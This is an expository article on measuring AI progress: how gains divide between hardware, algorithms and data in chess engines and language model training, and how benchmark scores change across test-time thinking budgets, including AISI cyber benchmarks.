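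For *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, slowed down the modern chess engine Stockfish 8 by limiting how many positions it could examine, matching each limit to an older processor. At the speed of a 100 MHz home computer from 1994, the engine still played at 2850, about the rating of the world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips.

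*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) repeats the experiment with measured Stockfish speeds on old processors and moves the date when Stockfish could have matched Kasparov to 1997. Ordinary engines on home computers reached his level in about 2006, so better software could have achieved this roughly ten years earlier. Hippke's first version of the experiment had implied about 15 years.

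The second experiment also measured how much rating Stockfish 8 lost each time Hippke halved its computing power:

| Positions examined per move | Elo | Average loss per halving since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17.5 million | 3302 | – |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 24 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 76 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 179 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 268 |

Doubling the speed therefore adds about ten times as many rating points on a very slow machine as on a fast one. The flat 70 points per doubling often quoted on chess forums is about right only in the middle of the table.

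Even if every doubling of computing power is assumed to add the same number of rating points, the arithmetic can go wrong. One forum comment from 2021 credits software with about 70% of Stockfish's recent progress, comparing 700 points from software over eight years with 375 points from a 400-fold increase in computing power. At the comment's own rate of 70 points per doubling, a 400-fold increase is 8.6 doublings and adds about 605 points, which would cut software's share to 54%. The 400 may be a mistake for 40, since a 40-fold increase would add about 373 points. Hippke later found that good desktop processors had become only about eight times as fast over those years.

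The comment was a reply to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had offered up to $10,000 for a better experiment. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), he divides progress into three factors: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. The third is hard to isolate because programmers design each engine for the machines of its day. Christiano proposed two matches to put bounds on it:

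- The old engine plays on its original hardware, and the tester finds out how little computing power the new engine needs to beat it. This measures improvement at the job the old engine was built for.
- The new engine plays on its own modern hardware, and the tester finds out how much computing power the old engine needs to keep up. This measures the same improvement plus adaptation.

If the new engine needed 1% of the old hardware in the first match, and the old engine needed 10,000 times the new hardware in the second, software would have improved 100-fold by the first measure and 10,000-fold by the second. Most published rates of software progress would fall between the two.

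Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, tried a version of both matches with Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, which are about eight years apart. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13. Stockfish 13 matched Stockfish 3 with about a 27th of the computing power, though over only ten games. The two factors are close, so adaptation probably mattered little over this period.

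Hippke also gave Stockfish 3 the eightfold speed-up that desktop processors had achieved. It gained 189 points, half of Stockfish 13's lead of 379, and Hippke concluded that hardware explained about half of the progress. That share looks too high, because the 379-point lead was measured at equal computing power. The lead is therefore all due to software, and the hardware gain comes on top of it. Measured in doublings of speed, hardware contributed three and software the equivalent of five, which puts hardware's share at 38%.

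The gap was much wider for Rebel 6, a strong engine from the 1990s. With the same computing power as Stockfish 13, it drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest, which put it about 941 points behind. Stockfish 13 is rated 3630 on a modern machine, so Rebel would be rated about 2689 there, up from 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. The faster machine therefore accounts for 274, or 23%, of the 1,215 points between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish on the modern machine.

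That calculation changes the hardware first, and there is no rating for Stockfish 13 on the Pentium. We can estimate it roughly, because Stockfish 13 matched Rebel's strength on modern hardware while examining only 20,000 positions per move. Rebel examined about 90,000 on the Pentium. If Stockfish 13 could also examine 90,000 there, and gained as much from the extra positions as Stockfish 8 did, its rating would be about 3,060. Changing the software first would then leave about 570 points, or 47% of the gain, for hardware, and hardware's average share across the two orders would be 35%. Stockfish 13 might well examine fewer positions than Rebel on such an old chip, which would make hardware's share even higher.

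A large enough gap in software can outweigh any affordable amount of hardware. *The future of computer chess* (2025), a discussion on the TalkChess forum, mentions a match on 2020 hardware between Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from 2005, and a single-core Stockfish from 2020. Fruit had 1,000 times as much time and still lost heavily.

Many chess ratings also exaggerate progress because developers test each new version against older versions of the same engine. In the Stockfish team's own tests, version 13 leads version 3 by 631 points, compared with 379 on a list that includes many different engines. This is probably because two versions of one engine evaluate positions in much the same way, so the one that searches a little further ahead finds nearly everything its opponent finds and more. Regan quotes a 1990 study by Hans Berliner and colleagues, who ran many self-play experiments and complained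 that projected gains had "time and again" exceeded the real ones. Hippke's table also comes from Stockfish 8 playing itself, so its losses per halving are probably too large, and the engine may have been even stronger on old machines than the table suggests.

### Memory, stored results and neural networks

Simulations of old computers often only reduce a new computer's speed. Hippke slowed Stockfish 8 but left its memory constant, which may be unrealistic for the oldest machines. One contributor to *The future of computer chess* proposes a strict rule for home computers of the 1980s and early 1990s: if an algorithm doesn't fit into 64 kilobytes of program storage and 8 kilobytes of working memory, its success may be due to hardware progress.

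Fichte and colleagues took the opposite approach and limited every solver to 512 megabytes on both computers. That made the cells comparable, but it left almost all of the 2019 machine's 128 gigabytes unused. Doubling the limit made little difference to the solvers they checked. For the largest linear programs, though, whether a solver can run at all depends on memory. When researchers published one with 29 million variables in 2008, no solver could handle it, and the methods suited to it needed at least 256 gigabytes. In 2009 a solver that kept part of its data on disk took 139 days to solve it. About ten years later, a machine with 2 terabytes of memory took 16.5 hours.

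Programs can also store the results of earlier computation. Endgame tables list the result of perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces. The complete set takes up 140 terabytes, and a supercomputer calculated it. Looking up a move in these tables takes an engine very little computation, so a test that counts only the computing power used during the game would credit software with the supercomputer's work. Hippke estimates that the tables add about 50 Elo points and left them out of the engine matches. Christiano wanted testers to exclude any stored knowledge that took more computing power to produce than the old engine's makers had available, or at least to measure its effect.

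Another contributor to *The future of computer chess* argues that people could easily beat the old engines on their original hardware by taking the best one and tuning all its parameters on a modern computer. The contributor counts this as software progress, although nobody could have done the tuning in practice at the time.

Neural networks are the hardest case. Since version 12, Stockfish has judged positions with a network trained using far more computing power than anyone had in the 1990s. Part of Stockfish 13's lead over Rebel therefore comes from modern hardware, though the test counts it as a software gain. Stockfish 8 has no network, so it is the fairer choice for old machines. Networks can also run poorly on old machines. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a large network, would reach a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish 8 needed only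 about half the computing power for the same rating.

A reply to Christiano extends the argument to the board game Go. KataGo, a neural-network program, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core while trying only one line of play per move, and the commenter says that older programs can't reach that level even on large clusters. In a four-cell test, nearly all of this would count as a software gain. But the search methods behind KataGo are fairly old, and the commenter attributes most of the gain to hardware that made training large networks practical. Christiano replied that evidence from other kinds of software should still be informative about neural networks. To measure how much of KataGo's strength is due to hardware, a tester would have to limit the computing power used in training as well as in play. Limiting it in training matters even more for language models, because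 some improvements in method help only in large training runs.

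## Dividing training progress between computing power, algorithms and data

Anyone can run a chess engine from the 1990s on a modern desktop. But to learn how well its training methods from five years ago would have used the chips that trained its newest language model, a laboratory would have to spend about as much as it spent on that model. Nobody does this, so researchers estimate the contributions of computing power, algorithms and data from small experiments and from whatever models the laboratories have published.

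### Effective compute

*Effective compute* is training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency over a reference method. Suppose a laboratory used $10^{24}$ FLOP last year and uses $4 \times 10^{24}$ this year, and last year's method would have needed $16 \times 10^{24}$ to match this year's model. The new method has a *compute-equivalent gain* of 4, and effective compute has risen 16-fold. On a logarithmic scale, half of that rise comes from extra computation and half from the method.

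"Equally good" can mean an equal benchmark score or an equal *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. The simplest way to estimate the gain is to pick a score, find the models that reached it with less and less training computation over the years, and draw a line through them. Anson Ho, who reviewed the published estimates for Epoch AI in 2026, calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. It needs no theory of how models improve, but each line is fitted to only a handful of models, so one unusual pair can badly distort the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolating from that pair alone would give a fivefold saving every month, or about 240 million-fold in a year.

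### The eight-month halving time

Ho was also the lead author of the best-known estimate, which fits one statistical model to all the data instead of drawing separate lines. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, along with their losses on standard collections of text. They started from a known *scaling law*, a formula for how loss falls as models grow:

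$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. To allow for progress, they multiplied $N$ and $D$ by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date, so a model from 2022 counts as larger than a model of the same size from 2016. Training takes about $6ND$ FLOP, so the growth rates of the two factors add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

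They found that the computation needed to reach a fixed loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a nearly threefold gain each year, or about 22,000-fold when extrapolated from 2014 to 2023. The computation actually used in training grew about a million-fold over the same years, which accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. When they averaged over the possible orders in which the factors could change, as in the SAT example, larger models and datasets explained 60% to 95% of the improvement in prediction.

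The figure of 22,000 should be treated with caution because no comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000. The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change over time, and these fitted nearly as well, so they couldn't tell from the data whether that assumption holds.

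Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, challenges another assumption, that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. If laboratories with better methods train on less data because they need less to release a leading product, the largest datasets belong to laboratories with weaker methods, and extra data appears to reduce loss by less than it really does. The fit then attributes too much of the improvement to the passing years, so the estimate of algorithmic progress is too high. If the laboratories with the best methods also have the most data, the estimate is too low.

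Whitfill works this through in a simplified model that includes only data. The estimated rate of progress is $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$, where $\beta_{\text{year}}$ is how fast loss falls with time and $\beta$ is how fast it falls with more data. $\beta$ is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. If selection explained the whole difference, the estimated rate would be about nine times too high, and the true halving time would be six years instead of eight months.

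Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the two values of $\beta$ could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their data. Still, modest selection can change the estimate greatly. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between method quality and dataset size gave an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 gave 93%. Ho has since said the objection could be "quite a devastating rebuttal".

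### Retraining old and new methods

Experiments avoid Whitfill's problem because researchers choose the method and the amount of computation themselves. In an *ablation*, they remove an improvement from a modern model, retrain the model and measure how much more computation it needs to reach the same loss.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this for major innovations from 2012 to 2023. Their oldest reference method was the LSTM, a network that reads text in order and keeps a running memory of it. The transformer, which can compare all the tokens in a passage directly, began replacing it in 2017. Together, the innovations they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, measured at a loss that a transformer reaches with about $10^{15}$ FLOP. From other studies they added a factor of 2 for *mixture-of-experts* models (which run only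 part of the network for each token), 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The product is about 76, and the estimate of 22,000 is 290 times as large.

Most of the missing factor seems to appear only in larger training runs. In the first version of the study, the gain over the LSTM was 6.3 at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Suppose loss falls with computation $C$ as $C^{-a}$ for the old method and as $C^{-b}$ for the new one. The compute-equivalent gain is then proportional to

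$$C^{\,b/a - 1}$$

The gain is the same at every scale if the exponents are equal, but it grows with scale if the new method has the larger exponent. An improvement whose gain grows in this way is *scale-dependent*. The two measured gains imply that each tenfold increase in computation multiplied the gain by about 2.6.

Gundlach and colleagues found two large improvements whose benefit depends on scale. One is the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. The other is "Chinchilla rebalancing", a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing a training budget between parameters and data. For a large 2023 training run, about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, they estimate a 352-fold gain from the transformer, a 3.7-fold gain from the rebalancing and a 2.6-fold gain from all improvements whose benefit doesn't depend on scale. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent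 changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

That total was 6,930 in the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, though the scale-dependent share was also close to 90%. They put the remaining gap to Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000 at a factor of 6.5, but that estimate covers only 2014 to 2023. If the computing power needed had halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023, the total would be about 93,000 and the gap a factor of about 28. Better data and many small innovations could explain some of the gap.

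The bigger worry is that the LSTM experiments used less than $10^{17}$ FLOP, so the figure for 2023 extrapolates the trend by five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers well, and almost nobody has done this for large LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might scale better and reduce the transformer's lead.

Another weakness of ablations is that gains from separate improvements don't always multiply. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that multiplying the separate gains from the changes between an early transformer and a modern one predicts a total gain of a factor of 3.5. Making all the changes at once gave a factor of only 1.3.

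Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, independently found the same contrast between small and large gains in experiments on a small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold, compared with 10- to 50-fold for the transformer at large scale. However, one of the three was FlashAttention, which mainly saves time by moving less data between parts of a chip. Gundlach and colleagues classify it as a change that doesn't affect the FLOP count, so part of the 3.5-fold gain may not belong in a measure of computation.

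### One switch measured as years of progress

Scale-dependent improvements complicate any annual rate of progress. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes gives the example of a field that switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changes only the size of its training runs. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018, a comparison with the LSTM shows a further tenfold algorithmic gain over those seven years, or 39% a year, even though nobody improved an algorithm in that time.

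Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with mixture-of-experts models of increasing size. The models' efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2. An annual rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little without a named reference method.

The zero depends on mixture-of-experts models having the same advantage at every scale, and they may not. Forethought cites one study that estimated a 7-fold gain at $10^{22}$ FLOP and another that estimated a 20-fold gain at $10^{20}$ FLOP. Both found that the gain rises with scale, though their estimates of its size conflict.

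### Better data

Ho and colleagues could not tell whether newer models needed less data because their algorithms used it better or because the data was better. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated these two effects by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public dataset. They trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP.

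Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so the models were scored on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain in efficiency and better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The combined gain was about 44-fold in six years, with data accounting for about two-thirds of it on a logarithmic scale. The two kinds of improvement worked largely independently. A statistical model that simply added their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

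The experiment's modest gain from models is compatible with the findings of Gundlach and colleagues, although they attribute most progress to two changes, the transformer and Chinchilla rebalancing. The experiment leaves out most of the effect of both. Its oldest recipe, GPT-2 from 2019, was already a transformer, and its largest run used a tenth of the roughly $10^{20}$ FLOP at which, according to Forethought's summary, Chinchilla rebalancing begins to help.

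The gain from better data may shrink in larger models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from having junk removed from its training text, but a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large training run has to repeat it many times, which makes the model worse than one trained on a single pass through a larger, messier collection. Patel and Han also argue that much of the work on models shouldn't be valued by efficiency, because its main purpose was to make very large training runs possible. Without that work, training can become unstable or run out of memory.

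*Distillation*, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can make data look even more valuable. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of the training computation, an apparent gain of more than 30-fold. But DistilBERT couldn't have existed without BERT, and training both took 3% more computation than training BERT alone. Distillation reduces the computation needed for the next model to reach an existing level of performance, but it doesn't by itself let a laboratory get better performance from its largest training run.

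### Hardware work counted as algorithmic progress

Measuring training in dollars adds the price of hardware to the mixture. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. A recent replication called nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about a 600th of the price. Byrnes suggests a rough breakdown:

| Source | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
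| Code tuned to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

He chose these guesses to fit the total, but they show how several ordinary improvements can multiply to 600, with each contributing less than a third of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

Gains from tuning code to the hardware are the easiest to count twice. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that training efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, including gains from better ways of running a model on its chips. Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, suspects that some of this is double-counting. Suppose a laboratory gets 60% of its chips' peak speed. It buys more chips, and problems with the connections between them reduce that to 40%. Its engineers then fix the problems, which restores the 60%. If the laboratory records the repair as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts the new chips at 60%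 of their peak, its estimate of effective compute is 1.5 times too high.

### Catching up with a score that someone else has reached

Many estimates of algorithmic progress measure how quickly the computing power needed to match an existing model falls. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this "catch-up" progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He distinguishes it from frontier progress, or how much algorithmic improvements help a laboratory build a model more capable than any before it.

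Scher compared models from 2023 to 2025 using an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen score thresholds, he drew a line through the models that reached it with less training computation than any earlier model. On the median line, the computation needed fell 16-fold a year. The average across the lines, weighted by his confidence in each, was 57-fold. His overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

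The individual lines showed falls ranging from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The steepest began with Grok 3, which used a great deal of computation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same threshold with far less about a week later, too soon for algorithms to have improved that much. When a commenter objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B drove the results, Scher removed both. The average dropped to 44 but the median stayed at 16, so the median is the safer figure to quote.

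The method also leaves out the computation a model uses while answering. Scher scored reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, at their highest effort setting. In one comparison, the small reasoning model Qwen3-30B-A3B beat the older Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training computation. But it was more expensive to use, because it cost about as much per token and wrote many more tokens. The two models had scored about the same before their final stages of training. Some of the apparent saving in training was therefore offset by the higher cost of each answer. Later models may also have had more preparation for the particular benchmarks in the index.

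Ho's best guess in 2026 was that training efficiency rose about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, counting all stages of training. He reached it after finding published estimates and error ranges that ran from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, and he didn't rely on any single number. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho found this odd because the two designs are not that different. He thinks better data and scale-dependent improvements both explain part of the discrepancy, but he isn't sure they explain all of it. Recent models have improved without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent improvements.

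### Holding computing power fixed

In *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), Ho asked which is larger: the extra computation 2020 algorithms would need to match 2024 algorithms, or the computation 2024 algorithms could save while still matching 2020 algorithms. The two amounts differ when improvements depend on scale, just as Christiano's two proposed chess matches could give different answers.

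Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, shows what this does to an annual estimate. His numbers are invented. A company trains its best model of 2025 with $10^{25}$ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with $3 \times 10^{25}$. The 2025 algorithms would have needed $10^{26}$ to match the newer model, so the gain is

$$\frac{10^{26}}{3 \times 10^{25}} \approx 3.3$$

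Now the company runs the 2026 algorithms with only $10^{25}$ FLOP. The 2025 algorithms would need $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to match that smaller model, so the gain is 2.5. Both calculations use the same new algorithms, and the gains differ because of the threefold increase in computation.

His numbers fill in a four-cell table like the one for SAT solvers. Each entry is the computation that the 2025 algorithms would need for the same result, in units of $10^{25}$ FLOP:

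| | $10^{25}$ FLOP | $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 algorithms | 1 | 3 |
| 2026 algorithms | 2.5 | 10 |

Adding the computing power first gives a factor of 3 for hardware and 3.3 for algorithms. Changing the algorithms first gives 2.5 for algorithms and 4 for hardware. The total gain is a factor of 10 in either order, but hardware's share of it on a logarithmic scale is 48% when computing power is added first and 60% when the algorithms are changed first.

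A company should use 3.3 to measure how much computation its new algorithms saved on the model it trained, and a forecaster should use 2.5 to predict progress with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson is interested in the second case because a "software intelligence explosion" would involve AI systems improving AI algorithms much faster than anyone could build chips. To judge whether such a process would speed up or slow down, forecasters often divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Using 2.5 instead of 3.3 lowers this ratio by about a quarter.

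Davidson considers that correction small, guessing that companies measure their progress often enough to keep it so. Over longer periods it can be much larger. In his other invented example, mixture-of-experts models give only a 1.1-fold gain in small training runs but a 4-fold gain in runs of $10^{25}$ FLOP, so anyone who waits for the large runs before measuring will credit the original discovery with gains that depended on later hardware. Forethought makes the comparison with figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' study. Algorithms brought a 21,400-fold gain with the historical growth in computation, but only a 155-fold gain with computation held at $10^{18}$ FLOP, so holding computation fixed removes about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Companies could show how large the correction is today by publishing results for their new algorithms at the previous year's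 scale, as Davidson asks.

### Cheaper training and better reasoning

A compute-equivalent gain is by definition an efficiency gain. A laboratory may use the saved compute to train a better model that solves new problems, but a tenfold gain in training efficiency is not evidence that it has done so.

The efficiency figure could sometimes hide a reasoning gain. If the measured trend continued, an LSTM would need about $4.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to match the early type of transformer at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or 352 times as much. Nobody has trained an LSTM near that scale. If its loss levelled off before reaching the transformer's, no amount of computation would let it catch up, and the factor of 352 would be meaningless.

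Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability either. Training a model to follow instructions can make it far more useful without improving how efficiently it learned to predict text. Gundlach and colleagues also cite an estimate that the first reasoning models improved as much as they would have with ten times the computation in *pretraining*, the main stage of learning from text. But each answer cost much more to produce, and a count of training FLOP leaves that out.

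Gains that researchers credit to algorithms can also depend on hardware. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at $10^{16}$ FLOP, algorithms may have become only 20 times as efficient over a decade. Chips improving at their traditional pace, doubling every two years, would have improved 32-fold in that time. Only developers with very large computing budgets got algorithmic gains in the thousands. If those budgets stopped growing, measured algorithmic progress would probably slow too, partly because some improvements would be harder to find. A method that performs worse than the old one at $10^{15}$ FLOP might perform much better at $10^{25}$, but a laboratory that can run only the small test would discard it.

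## Measuring scores across a range of thinking budgets

A model's score can depend heavily on how much computation it uses for each answer, which training FLOP counts don't include. A *budget sweep* runs the same model with thinking budgets from very small to very large to measure how its score changes across that range.

### How to run a budget sweep

Testers running a sweep must first choose a unit for the thinking budget, because seconds, FLOP, tokens and dollars respond to different kinds of gain. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recommends declaring one unit and reporting separately any resource that doesn't convert into it. Tokens are the easiest to count, but testers must decide which ones to include. McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) count everything the tested model reads and writes, but not the tokens of a second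 model that grades some of the answers. METR would also count costs outside the model, such as the price of any experiments the model runs.

Budgets should span several orders of magnitude because scores often rise with the logarithm of the budget. The method that takes the least compute is to let every attempt run up to the largest budget and record when it succeeds. If a model solves a task after 300,000 tokens, the task counts as solved at every larger budget and unsolved at every smaller one, so one set of attempts gives the whole curve. METR warns that separate runs at each budget can give different results from this method. A model told its limit may plan its work to fit.

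The next step is to check whether the curve is still rising at the largest budget. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score $y$ at the cap with the score at half the cap:

$$g = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Dividing the gain from a doubling by $\log_{10} 2$, about 0.30, gives the gain from a tenfold increase. A model that scores 62% with 5 million tokens and 63% with 10 million gains about 3.3 points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak if $g$ is below 1 point. If the score is still rising faster than that, the last score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

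A flat curve also needs to be checked against how the attempts ended. In the tests without feedback, the testing software ended 94% of attempts on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, because the model had given three equivalent answers in a row. The models may have been unable to make further progress, or the software may have stopped some of them too early. On TerminalBench, where models carry out tasks on a computer's command line, about a third of attempts ran out of tokens, so a larger budget might well have raised the score.

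Comparing generations of models requires testing them all over the same range of budgets and under the same rules. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert questions from many fields, letting a model submit more answers after the first one increased its score by 25 points if the software told it whether each answer was right. Without that feedback, the increase was 9 points. Scores also depend on how the budget is divided. One attempt with 5 million tokens solved 42% of the HLE questions, while ten attempts with 500,000 tokens each solved 61%, counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeded. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath three of them did better with one long attempt.

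### Turning a curve into a number

METR compares several ways to summarize a capability curve. In the invented example from earlier, the old system scores 40%, 50% and 60% with 1, 10 and 100 minutes per task and then levels off, while System B scores 50%, 65% and 80% at the same budgets.

| Measure | Old system | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score with 10 minutes | 50% | 65% |
| Score at the plateau | 60% | No plateau by 100 minutes |
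| Time needed to score 50% | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Time needed to score 65% | Never reaches it | 10 minutes |
| Gain per tenfold increase in time | 10 points, up to the plateau | 15 points |

A score at a fixed budget is enough if every curve levels off early, but here B's lead grows from 10 points to 20 as the budget increases. But a low cap can be useful because it keeps a benchmark from becoming too easy. METR quotes AISI as saying that without a cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates on one set of tasks were too high to calculate time horizons.

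Testers can avoid choosing an arbitrary budget by reporting the score at which a system plateaus, but some systems don't plateau within the range testers can afford. Testers can also measure efficiency as the budget a system needs to reach a fixed score, though this is finite only if the system can reach that score.

Returns to spending are a useful measure when a curve keeps rising, but a system with high returns can still have low scores. A system that scored 5%, 20% and 35% would have the same returns as B. A percentage point is also worth more near the top of the scale. For tasks where failures are costly, METR suggests $-\log_{10}(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of success. By this measure, a rise from 90% to 99% is a gain of 1, and a rise from 40% to 45% is a gain of about 0.04. If users can put a price on both success and spending, they can also use METR's framework to compare systems,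 each at the budget that gives it the most value after costs.

A straight line on a logarithmic budget axis can look like steady progress, although each equal gain takes ten times as much computation as the one before. Simply retrying problems can produce a similar line. METR cites AlphaCode, a program-writing system that solved almost no problems on its first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. Between those last two figures, each tenfold increase in tries added about 5 points. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* argues that such a chart therefore gives little evidence on whether o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, used its extra computation better than brute force would have.

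No single number describes B, so the simplest remedy is to publish the curve of its scores against thinking budget. The AI researcher Noam Brown proposed this for benchmarks in general in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the ICML conference in 2026. Brown also wants companies to revise their safety frameworks to cover realistic use with large amounts of computation, because a test at one small budget can miss a dangerous ability.

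### Seven benchmarks at up to 100 million tokens

McFadyen and colleagues ran the broadest sweep of this kind so far. The main part of their study covers six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three successive versions each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5. Each model made five attempts at each task with feedback and five without. When an attempt grew too long for the model's working memory, the model replaced the earlier part with its own summary and continued.

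The table gives the models' average gain when the thinking budget rises from the largest in common use to the study's cap. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget over that range.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
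| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| HLE | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues group TerminalBench with SWE-Bench Pro as benchmarks where models gain little from budgets above the usual size. But TerminalBench was capped at only 1.4 times the usual budget, and over that short range scores rose almost as steeply as on FrontierMath. All six models were still improving at the cap. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

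The measured gain also depends heavily on the starting budget. AISI's post on the same research, *More compute, more capability*, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Most of that improvement must come below the upper end of the usual budgets, which is the table's starting point.

The clearest plateau was on HealthBench, where all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens and raising the budget more than 600-fold added a third of a point. One possible reason is that the models had no tools on this benchmark and couldn't test their advice as they could test a program. McFadyen and colleagues also suggest that the answers may depend on knowledge that longer thinking doesn't supply, or that the grading may not register further improvements. More attempts did help. The share of cases with at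 least one fairly good answer rose from 50% with one long attempt to 78% with ten short ones, although a user would still need some way to pick out the good answer.

The two remaining benchmarks come from earlier AISI cybersecurity tests and cover a partly different set of models. One consists of 71 short hacking puzzles with a cap of 50 million tokens, and all ten models tested on it were still improving at the cap. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack with a cap of 100 million tokens. The oldest and newest models tested on it both levelled off, the oldest at a low score and the newest at a high one, so a flat curve alone can't show whether a model is weak or has nearly finished the benchmark.

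Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks compared, and on three of them the gains were clearly concentrated on harder tasks. The comparison leaves out the seventh benchmark, The Last Ones, because it is a single task. Reliability rose on every benchmark except HealthBench. Newer models also needed fewer tokens on four of the six, but there was no clear reduction on FrontierMath or HLE. The token comparison could be unfair to newer models because they solve harder and therefore longer tasks, but the main pattern was the same when the researchers kept only tasks that every model could solve.

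Whether an improvement counts as a gain in reach or in reliability depends partly on the number of attempts, because a task counts as within reach after two successes. Suppose an old model solves a task 10% of the time and a new one solves it 50% of the time. In five attempts, the old model has an 8% chance of succeeding at least twice and the new one has an 81% chance. The test would usually record a gain in reach, even though the old model could already solve the task.

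Averages also hide some losses. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Cyber tasks at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens

The budget can change the apparent speed of progress as well as the score. AISI estimates the length of cyber tasks, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model succeeds on 80% of the time. For the best recent models, raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, increased this time horizon about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14.

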